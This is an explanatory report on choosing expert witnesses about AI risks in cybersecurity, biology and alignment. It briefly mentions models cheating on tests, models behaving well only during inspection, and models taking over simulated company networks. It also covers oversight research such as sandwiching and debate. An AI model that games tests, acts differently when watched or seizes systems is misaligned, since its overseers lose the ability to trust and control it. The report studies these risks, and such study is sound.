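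On 11 May Google announced that it had detected the first known case of a major cybercrime group using AI to discover an unknown flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a mass scale. This is evidence against the view that criminals would stay with their old methods. It also partly supports the practitioners, because the group probably used something other than Mythos, which was then available only to selected organisations. One case is not enough to predict how many other groups will follow, which is a question for the analysts who track criminals.

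The practitioners were right about repairs. Anthropic conceded in its May update that people could not check, report and repair flaws as fast as the model found them, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. By November, maintainers had repaired 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, or about 12%. The practitioners saw the backlog as a reason not to panic about a faster way of finding flaws, while Anthropic thought it meant a dangerous period in which attackers could find and exploit flaws long before defenders closed them.

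Anthropic's conclusion seems stronger if attackers can get such a model, because an attacker may need only one of the many flaws a defender has to repair. Epoch AI likewise expected that if these abilities became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. A committee that accepted each side's best-supported point, the laboratories' that exploitation is getting faster and the practitioners' that repair is slow, would therefore have more reason to worry than one that listened to only one side.

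### The specialists whom both sides left out

Glasswing's partners mostly make or maintain widely used software. Schneier and Lie thought it sensible to start with those companies, since they could patch first, but argued that this left a gap. Models are weak on unfamiliar software, including not only medical devices but also industrial control systems and regional banks' systems, and Anthropic's engineers don't know those systems well enough to make up for it. An attacker who knew them and had access to the model would have an advantage over equally knowledgeable defenders without access.

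They therefore wanted access for people such as control-systems engineers and medical-device security researchers, with funding for academics and civil-society groups. They wrote that fifty companies could not substitute for the expertise of the whole research community. They also asked for independent audits and for laboratories to publish overall performance figures, including false alarms.

One reader commented beneath the essay that each new user given access might misuse the model or let it leak. Another doubted that anyone needs a model like Mythos to find flaws in medical devices and control systems, because their software is already so insecure. If so, the specialists could do more good with money for repairs than with access to the model. Only someone who works on these devices can say which is needed more, so a hearing on hospitals or power grids should probably include such a person,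 even if they have never used a frontier model.

In October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access, and security teams can apply to join it. This partly provides what Schneier and Lie wanted. But the company still decides who qualifies, which gives it some influence over the people best placed to criticise it.

### Cryptographers and the weaknesses nobody would name

Cryptographers design and attack the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. Few of them defend networks or train models, and they had mostly followed the Mythos dispute without taking part. In December 2026 they became the experts in greatest demand, although most of them lacked the facts.

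On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics chosen to resist quantum computers. The notice, quoted in Tangermann (2026), said that AI laboratories had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". This was more cautious than the article's headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*. The government did not name the systems. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish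 their methods.

Accounts differ on whether the government also tried to stop the research. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration had asked the laboratories to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them had done so. VandeHei wrote that the laboratories had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

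Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, opposed any slowdown. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, so that others have time to respond. But it argues that cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, and that halting research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser was protecting the field's autonomy, as the National Academy of Sciences panel did in 1982, and also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, though neither fact makes the argument wrong. Ben-Sasson (2026), also a cryptographer, likewise saw no immediate threat in the essay *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, but warned against dismissing Anthropic's published work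 on post-quantum methods.

Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, argued in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the government should brief cryptographers on the danger and let them talk about it, and that NIST should speak for the government instead of the NSA. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so people have reason to wonder whether it is telling them everything. Soghoian also complained that the people who make cybersecurity policy often lack the background to evaluate it.

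There is a reasonable case for keeping the details secret, because naming the affected systems now would show attackers where to look. Software companies usually get about 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder publishes it, but replacing a weak piece of mathematics can take years because every system that relies on it has to change. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027.

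Soghoian's proposal could still work without publication if the government let a few cryptographers with no stake in the laboratories examine the findings and report how serious they are. Until then, a reporter who calls an eminent cryptographer can learn how such weaknesses usually arise and how long replacement takes, but should ask whether that person has seen the findings.

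## Biological risk: laboratory scientists, biosecurity specialists and model testers

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, can supply information to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The dispute is over how much this information helps a person who lacks the tacit knowledge needed for laboratory work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised the concern with the US Senate in 2023, and a New York Times investigation revived the dispute in April 2026.

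The answer largely decides whom the aide should call. If information is the obstacle, the aide should call model testers, who can measure how much of it a model has and repeat the test with each new release. If the obstacle is tacit knowledge, a tester who has never worked in a laboratory can't say how dangerous a high score is. The aide would then need practising biologists and people who know why past weapons programmes failed. Biosecurity specialists, who work to prevent deliberate and accidental outbreaks, have argued for both views.

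### Why weapons programmes struggled

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University who wrote *Barriers to Bioweapons*, bases her argument on the history of state bioweapons programmes. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, recounts how the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon from the Russian institute that had designed it to a plant in Kazakhstan. The plant received samples and extensive written instructions, but its staff could not make the weapon until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took another three years.

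On this account, some tacit knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not know they have it. Some is spread across the members of a team and disappears when the team splits up. A model that answers one person's questions could replace only part of this knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also complains that most assessments stop at the first stage, making the agent, although building a weapon takes several more stages, each requiring different skills.

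The Soviet case is good evidence that instructions alone are not enough. But the plant was part of a state programme meant to produce a weapon in quantity, and someone trying to start an outbreak might need much less. Its staff also couldn't get answers to questions from their instructions, as people can from a model.

Practising biologists make a similar case from their own training. Abi Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* draws on interviews with biosecurity professionals who had spent decades in laboratories. They described biology as an apprenticeship closer to plumbing or surgery than to other sciences, because people learn it by failing repeatedly next to someone experienced. Olvera's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and its own doctors, engineers and microbiologists. Its members sprayed what they believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody.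 A reader with laboratory experience commented that the essay slightly exaggerated how much skill the work takes, and that Aum had been freakishly incompetent. Even the most sceptical of the interviewees expected laboratory robots to eventually make the skill easier to transfer.

### Why other biologists think the barrier is lower

The best-known opposing case is Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), published by the research institute RAND. They think safety assessments are wrong to assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. As the blog post *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains, they count knowledge as tacit only if people can't easily put it into words. They then break laboratory know-how into separate capabilities and argue that a model could put guidance on each into words.

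Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, who had no scientific training but used the internet to teach himself to make a bomb. His notes show that he repeatedly ran into problems and worked out how to fix them. Brent and McKelvey consider that chemistry more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses. They also held long conversations with three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus.

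Breivik's case shows that persistence can replace training, at least in chemistry. But it is only one case, and the paper uses it because he succeeded, much as Olvera picked Aum because it failed. The conversations tested what the models wrote, not whether a beginner could carry it out. So the paper supports the claim that models can give correct instructions much better than the claim that correct instructions are enough for a beginner to succeed.

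Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, make a more moderate version of the argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026). They and four colleagues, who together have about 60 years of laboratory experience, accept that tacit knowledge exists but object to treating it as one thing. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, but that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They think the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills.

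This framing seems right because it asks which skills someone would need and how long each takes to learn. But outsiders can't easily check the claim about the simplest routes, because a full defence of it would amount to a guide. The aide also can't settle the matter by preferring people with laboratory experience, because both sides include such people.

### What a score on a virology test shows

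SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test with 57 virologists. It has 322 multiple-choice questions, many with images, about practical problems in experiments. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) explains that many questions came from the contributors' own work, and that the contributors tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine. The test is therefore an attempt to assess some tacit knowledge through written questions. Jasper Götting and colleagues, who published the test in 2025, reported that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the virologists.

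The virologists probably knew a good deal more than their average score of 22.1% suggests, because the marking was harsh. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that each question has between four and ten statements, and the test-taker must identify all the correct ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not ask colleagues. If a virologist were right about any single statement 74% of the time, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of getting all five right on a five-statement question would be 0.74⁵, or about 22%. Random guessing would give 3%. The models still scored higher than the virologists under the same rules.

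A high score shows that a model can give good advice to someone who describes a problem in a specialist's terms, which is close to what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise. One developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". The developer ran only the 107 questions that need no images, so its score may not be comparable with that of a company that used a different version.

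AI Frontiers' article goes much further, arguing that a few hundred people from top virology programmes used to have these skills, that hundreds of millions could now get them from a chatbot, and that the risk has therefore grown "by orders of magnitude". This argument works only if users gain roughly the skills the model has. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced an earlier test of hazardous knowledge, makes a more modest and better case for written tests. It concedes that getting equipment and materials may be the real bottleneck, but points out that automation could remove it and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around it.

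### What novices did with a model's help

Researchers have since tested whether people gain a model's abilities by using it. Zhang and colleagues gave written and computer-based biology problems to 57 novices, some with access to several models and some with only the internet. They estimated that the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, the novices with models did better than the experts, who had only the internet. However, the novices had ample time, which may have given them an advantage in this comparison. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, adds that average accuracy rose only from about 5% to about 17%, a large gain but still a low score.

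*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet without AI or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with some safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that represented the work of building a virus. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use, and the staff who marked the results did not know which group each sample came from.

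Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the three core tasks (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with models (5.2%). Chance could easily explain the difference. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models may therefore have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances.

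So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to succeed. At the actual success rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore doesn't prove that models don't help. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect.

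*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports slightly more favourable results for AI from a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory each had two attempts at a harmless procedure. Four of the five who had an AI model succeeded, as did three of the five who didn't. The difference was one person, and staff helped participants who got stuck. The qualitative findings are more useful. For example, people using an earlier version of the model repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none.

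Bad advice also mattered in the larger trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, reanalysed one of its tasks using participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Part of the task was planning done at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having chosen suitable materials. Only 12 of them succeeded in the laboratory, which suggested that the problem was poor laboratory technique. The notebooks showed that many had ordered both suitable and unsuitable materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had started their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was about 41%, not 21%.

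This weakens the trial as evidence for a tacit-knowledge barrier. People with models still did no better overall, but there is now a different possible reason for that result. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so they think a new trial could find more uplift. The same evidence could also support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that novices can't tell when a model is wrong. That would matter less with better models, but only another trial could show how much less.

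Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Brent and McKelvey had earlier complained that existing tests overlooked people who already have skills. In a written planning exercise described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with AI models and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of the plans was fully workable. According to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), in September 2026 the company described five worrying uses of Claude for biological research, all by scientists. There appears to be no published laboratory trial of experts.

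### Why the test and the trial disagree

Written tests and laboratory trials can give different results and both be accurate, because a test measures the model and a trial measures a person using it. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice whose experiment has failed has to notice that something is wrong, guess which details matter and then ask the model. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so even on written problems the novices were not making full use of the models' ability.

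In the laboratory, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, although a picture is an obvious way to show what has gone wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text, which fits the tacit-knowledge account. But participants who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this, so encouraging novices to use them more might not have helped.

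Model testers rely on written tests partly because few other methods are quick enough. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, wrote for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding how to release it. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was under way. Righetti proposed running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still informative.

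Scholars of weapons programmes and many laboratory scientists trust what people can do in the laboratory more than written tests. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would go further and observe working scientists using AI in their own experiments. Views don't divide neatly by profession, since Righetti works for an organisation that tests models, and SecureBio's laboratory scientists defend written tests. SecureBio also helped to create the virology test, so it has an interest in the scores being meaningful. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped to fund the laboratory trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design.

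For the aide, the practical difference is that a written test will tend to overstate what a beginner can do today, while a trial may understate what people could do with better models or more practice. A trial's results are also out of date by the time they are published.

### Can experts judge a model that outscores them?

If o3 beat 94% of virologists in their own specialties, it is fair to ask why a committee should listen to a virologist about AI's biological risks. Zhang and colleagues write that even human experts are losing the ability to evaluate models reliably. A virologist who can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one is not much help in judging a model's answers.

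Virologists' predictions have not been impressive. Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to guess them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians:

| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
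|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts came between the other two groups. There were only 17 virologists, so the gap could be partly luck, and Parry and colleagues warn against firm conclusions from one trial. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that laboratory scientists know best how hard laboratory work is, because the virologists greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed even without AI. Perhaps they had forgotten what it was like to be a beginner. They may also have pictured ordinary students, who get more guidance than the trial allowed.

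Experts also misjudged how fast the models would improve. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of the 46 experts and 22 superforecasters did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on the virology test until after 2030. o3 had done so by April 2025. The median expert in that survey put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists.

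After o3 had reached the score, Parry and colleagues asked their own forecasters a similar question. The median answer was 0.3%, compared with the first group's 1.5%, and it fell to 0.2% once the forecasters had seen the trial's results. The two groups contained different people, so this isn't a strict test. But either the second group thought the score mattered much less than the first had, or many of them hadn't taken it into account. Anyone questioning a witness who quotes the 1.5% should ask about this difference.

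The best argument in the virologists' favour is that virologists wrote the test. The model scored marks by agreeing with answers that other virologists had written and reviewed, so the profession as a whole could judge those questions even though most of its members, working alone against the clock, could not. Checking an answer with time and colleagues is also easier than producing one. And the danger depends partly on things the test leaves out, such as which mistakes would ruin an experiment and which a beginner could recover from. Only people who understood the laboratory work could see from the trial's notebooks that many participants counted as choosing well had then used the wrong materials.

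That reply is convincing about virologists' ability to judge whether a model's advice would work. It doesn't support trusting their guesses about how many novices would succeed or how good models will be in two years, which the surveys give some reason to doubt. The aide would learn more from a virologist who has read transcripts of people using a current model, or watched them work, than from an equally eminent one who has seen only the scores. Even that virologist's judgment may not be enough if models start giving advice on problems no virologist has solved, because nobody would have an answer to check the advice against.

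### The experts who stay quiet

The aide's list might also be missing the best people. Olvera claims in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* that those who understand biological risk best mostly work in laboratories, government agencies and national security, and don't write about it publicly. Olvera says advocacy and policy organisations fill the gap and have incentives to dwell on the worst cases. The series draws on interviews with biosecurity practitioners, but the essay includes no count of who speaks publicly and who doesn't.

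Some experts on biological risk probably keep quiet. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about malicious actors, the technical obstacles they face and the safety assessments of AI models is kept confidential to prevent misuse. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours let more than a dozen biosecurity experts answer questions anonymously so that they would feel free to speak (*What are experts in biosecurity worried about?*). In its *Anonymous answers*, eleven of them discussed how to handle dangerous information. One wanted to share it more widely, if responsibly, while another would disclose it publicly only when absolutely necessary. An expert with the second view would probably decline to testify at a televised hearing.

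But many people with laboratory experience take part in public work. SecureBio's scientists publish under their own names, 57 virologists helped with the test, and 35 of the 46 experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey reported expertise in laboratory biology. Those who stay quiet may also be no calmer than those who speak publicly. Olvera found practitioners more reassuring than the headlines, yet the virologists whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected far more novices to succeed than actually did.

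Practitioners also disagree widely with one another. Olvera asked two of them how many Americans have the skills and access to misuse published viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities alone, and Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, estimated 40 to 70. They differed mainly over how hard one step is and whether colleagues would notice someone working at night. In a closed briefing, a government specialist could tell the committee things that can't be said in public, but a committee that heard only Sharkey or only Montague would get an estimate about a hundred times higher or lower than the other's.

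## Alignment risk: machine-learning, safety and ethics researchers

Sharkey and Montague counted people who already exist, but there is nothing comparable to count for alignment risk. Its severe version has never happened, so no field has a record of preventing it or dealing with it afterwards.

Alignment risk has partial precedents. Models cheat on tests, automated welfare systems hurt people while doing what officials asked of them, and complicated machines such as reactors fail in ways their designers did not foresee. Different groups study these cases, and each has reasons to think its own are the most instructive. An aide who can't look for someone who has dealt with the problem before may be tempted to choose the most distinguished candidate instead.

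### The argument from eminence

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, which Fortune (2026) calls computer science's equivalent of the Nobel Prize. They helped develop neural networks, the method behind today's AI, when many of their colleagues expected little from it. They therefore have a good claim to understand how these systems learn, and they have been right before when most of their colleagues disagreed.

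Machine-learning researchers disagree about whether AI might kill everyone. In September 2026 the BBC asked Hinton whether the chance of that within ten years was above 10%, and he answered that 10% was not unreasonable, according to 董's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Bengio wrote in the same week that AI systems could already hack and persuade well enough to act against people's interests in seriously harmful ways. Three weeks later LeCun had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026).

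LeCun gave reasons at an event in Seoul, which the South Korean journalist 박 (2026) covered in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces knowledge people already have. He expects gradual progress in many fields, with no system suddenly becoming powerful enough to take over. He thinks that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

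If the committee trusted the most eminent machine-learning researchers, it would therefore have to both take extinction seriously and ignore it. A two-to-one majority is a weak basis for choosing between them. The press can use the same credentials to support either conclusion. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) recommended LeCun to readers frightened by "AI doomerism" and mentioned his more than 40 years in the field. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* introduced Bengio as another of the "godfathers".

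Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are experts on only part of the question. Training neural networks teaches people a lot about how such systems learn, but less about whether governments would notice a dangerous one in time. Hinton's warning that AI could design very nasty viruses is partly a claim about virology, and LeCun's comparison with jets is partly about aviation safety. They also have stakes in the answer. LeCun founded a company, AMI Labs, to build a different kind of AI, and Bengio's research organisation, LawZero, takes money from funders worried about existential risk.

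Polling more machine-learning researchers avoids relying on the views of three people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. This is evidence that the worry is not confined to a fringe, but it doesn't measure the risk itself. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines why experts' answers vary so much.

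The aide would do better to ask eminent witnesses which of their reasons depend on their own research. LeCun could probably defend the claim that current models mostly reproduce existing knowledge, and another machine-learning researcher could challenge it with results, but neither has special knowledge of jet safety.

### Safety researchers and the problem of supervision

AI safety researchers claim authority because they have worked on alignment risk longer than anyone else and have developed methods for studying it. One problem they study is how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a way to study this now, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than its supervisor but worse than an expert. For example, a person with no medical training might supervise a model that answers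 medical questions. The supervisor tries a technique for getting reliable answers, and a doctor then checks how well it worked.

In one such technique, debate, the model defends its answer against challenges from another system, often a copy of itself, and the supervisor decides which side won. Researchers hope that people can recognise a good argument even when they could not have found the answer themselves. If a technique works when a doctor is there to check, it might also work on problems that no human expert can solve. The experiment can't test that last step, which matters most for the severe risk, but it lets researchers discard techniques that fail even with an expert available.

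Safety researchers also disagree among themselves. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions or people gradually losing influence. Asked about the field's mistakes, interviewees mentioned relying too much on theoretical arguments, being insular, and putting people off with extreme views.

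McLean's sample was not representative. Everyone in it took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential organisation that several participants criticised. GPT-4 was a leading model at the time, so many of their views about technology may have changed. Still, a committee that hears one safety researcher should not assume it has heard the field's view.

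The complaint about insularity has some merit because much of the field grew up outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building a separate intellectual ecosystem, these researchers escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths. A good candidate may therefore have no professorship and few journal articles. But a long list of posts on the field's own forums doesn't show the aide that any outsider has looked for mistakes in the work.

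### Ethics researchers and safety engineers

AI ethics researchers base their claim to expertise on harms that have already happened. Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that when a system causes harm, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look at the institution that chose the objective, the history behind the system's data and the people who had no say. If hiring software rejects qualified women because a company's past managers did, it may be doing exactly what the company asked, so making it follow instructions more closely would not help.

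This experience bears on alignment because the phrase "aims its makers did not intend" sets the makers' aims as the standard, and an ethics researcher will ask whose aims those are. Some also argue that fears about loss of control assume AI works better than it does. That objection is weaker than it was a few years ago, because models have since taken over AISI's simulated company networks without human help. Roytburg and Miller also report a complaint from the other side, that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

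Engineers of safety-critical systems have a longer record than either group. Heidy Khlaaf, for instance, worked on the safety of both AI and systems such as nuclear plants. Engineers in this tradition list the ways a system could cause harm, estimate how likely each is, and change the design or its use until the risk is acceptable. They argue that "safety" already has a meaning, and that sellers should have to show a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. They could reasonably ask LeCun which standards would make AI safer than jets, and what evidence would show that a model met them.

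Their methods fit some AI systems better than others. Wang says conventional safety science keeps risks below an acceptable threshold under a technology's standard operating conditions. Unlike a braking system, a general-purpose model that millions of people use for different things hardly has such conditions. Engineers also don't normally worry that a component will behave well only during inspection. They can plan for that possibility, as they plan for sabotage, but they would need safety researchers to tell them how likely it is and how to look for it.

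### Who counts as a safety researcher

These groups disagree partly because the field of AI safety has no agreed boundary. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues studied how people come to belong to the field by examining web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), the long-term future and human extinction had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

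On this account, the activities reinforce one another. The paper opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads the books and forums it recommends, takes a job building language models, then finds that the same community is influencing governments. An aide who consulted a forecaster, a forum writer and a prizewinning researcher might therefore mistake their views for three independent opinions, when all three had learned from the same people.

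Ahmed and colleagues studied one community in depth, so they can't show that it is unusually closed. Ethics researchers also have their own conferences, funders and recommended reading. A belief isn't wrong just because someone acquired it from friends, and Gieryn's anatomists probably formed a close community too.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini used a philosophical method called conceptual engineering, which asks what a concept ought to mean, given what people need it for. They began with a definition many safety researchers would accept, under which AI safety includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They then quoted papers, websites and mission statements to show that people in the field often use a narrower definition, limited to catastrophes from future systems. Wikipedia's article, for example, defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harms, but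 describes it as especially concerned with existential risk.

They want the field to follow its broad definition, because the definition influences which research gets priority and whom policymakers treat as experts. They argue that political discussions of AI safety should include people who study social harms as well as those who study catastrophes. They also object to treating AI safety as only a branch of safety engineering, since this would exclude philosophical work on the goals of advanced systems and many proposals for governing them.

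Their evidence is a selection of quotations, so it shows that prominent people and organisations use the narrow definition but not how common it is. The broad definition also leaves out some ethics researchers because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge, much work on power, legitimacy and justice for people already harmed is not mainly about reducing harm. An aide who adopts the broad definition will also have more candidates for the same five seats.

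*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's 2026 meeting, treats the vagueness as useful. It combines an analysis of technical safety experiments, a map of who writes papers with whom, and a study of job advertisements. The experiments turn speculative dangers into something people can observe. On the map, people with mixed credentials link universities to companies, and in the advertisements, employers describe candidates for work that nobody has fully defined. The paper concludes that AI safety is a "space between fields", where universities, companies, non-profits and governments can cooperate without first agreeing what the field is.

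This explains why a safety researcher's CV may be hard to interpret, since an unusual mix of jobs can be a qualification. But the paper uses curated samples of experiments and publications, which can show how such careers work but not how typical they are. Job advertisements describe the skills employers hope to find, which the people they hire may not have.

### How separate are safety and ethics researchers?

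Safety and ethics researchers both complain that companies invest too little in preventing harm, and both study how to make models understandable and how to hold someone responsible for them. They disagree about which harms matter most and what would count as evidence. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

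To measure the gap, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of co-authorships linked people in the same category.

However, the method exaggerates the gap. Roytburg and Miller call an author "pure safety" only if all the matching keywords in that person's papers are safety terms, and "pure ethics" only if all are ethics terms. Two people who have written even one paper together therefore can't have opposite labels, so direct links between the two pure groups are ruled out by definition. Roytburg and Miller also classified 51% of these authors as "mixed", which is hard to reconcile with the idea of two isolated groups.

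Roytburg and Miller also found that the exchange depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors accounted for 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two groups. But when they shuffled the group labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence therefore seems to come from a few people writing papers with a great many others, rather than from the split.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers contain instead of who wrote them. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection, laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored how far each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. These were the results for the 3,536 papers with full text available:

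| How the paper treats the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Little or no substantive discussion ("disengagement") | 95.4% |
| Includes both fields' concerns without discussing their differences | 72 papers |
| Combines them while discussing their differences | 59 papers |
| Attacks the other field's approach | 32 papers |

Open hostility is rare in the research literature, appearing in under 1% of papers. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other side, but this comparison rests on about 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers. The study left out social media and forums, where the arguments may be fiercer.

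The 95.4% is less alarming than it looks, because a paper on how models handle noisy data would count as disengaged even if it had no reason to mention ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh nevertheless describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the disagreement. The scores are also uncertain. When the researchers checked 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was initially only 0.48 on one scale and 0.38 on the other, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

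The study's more useful finding is that the two fields meet on the question of how to give AI systems values. About a third of the papers that seriously discussed the other field dealt with it, compared with about a tenth of the papers that didn't. Some used a safety method, such as training a model on people's preferences, to address the ethical question of whose preferences should count. Others doubted that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. A witness who has worked on this problem could probably explain both sides to a committee better than two witnesses who had never read each other's work.

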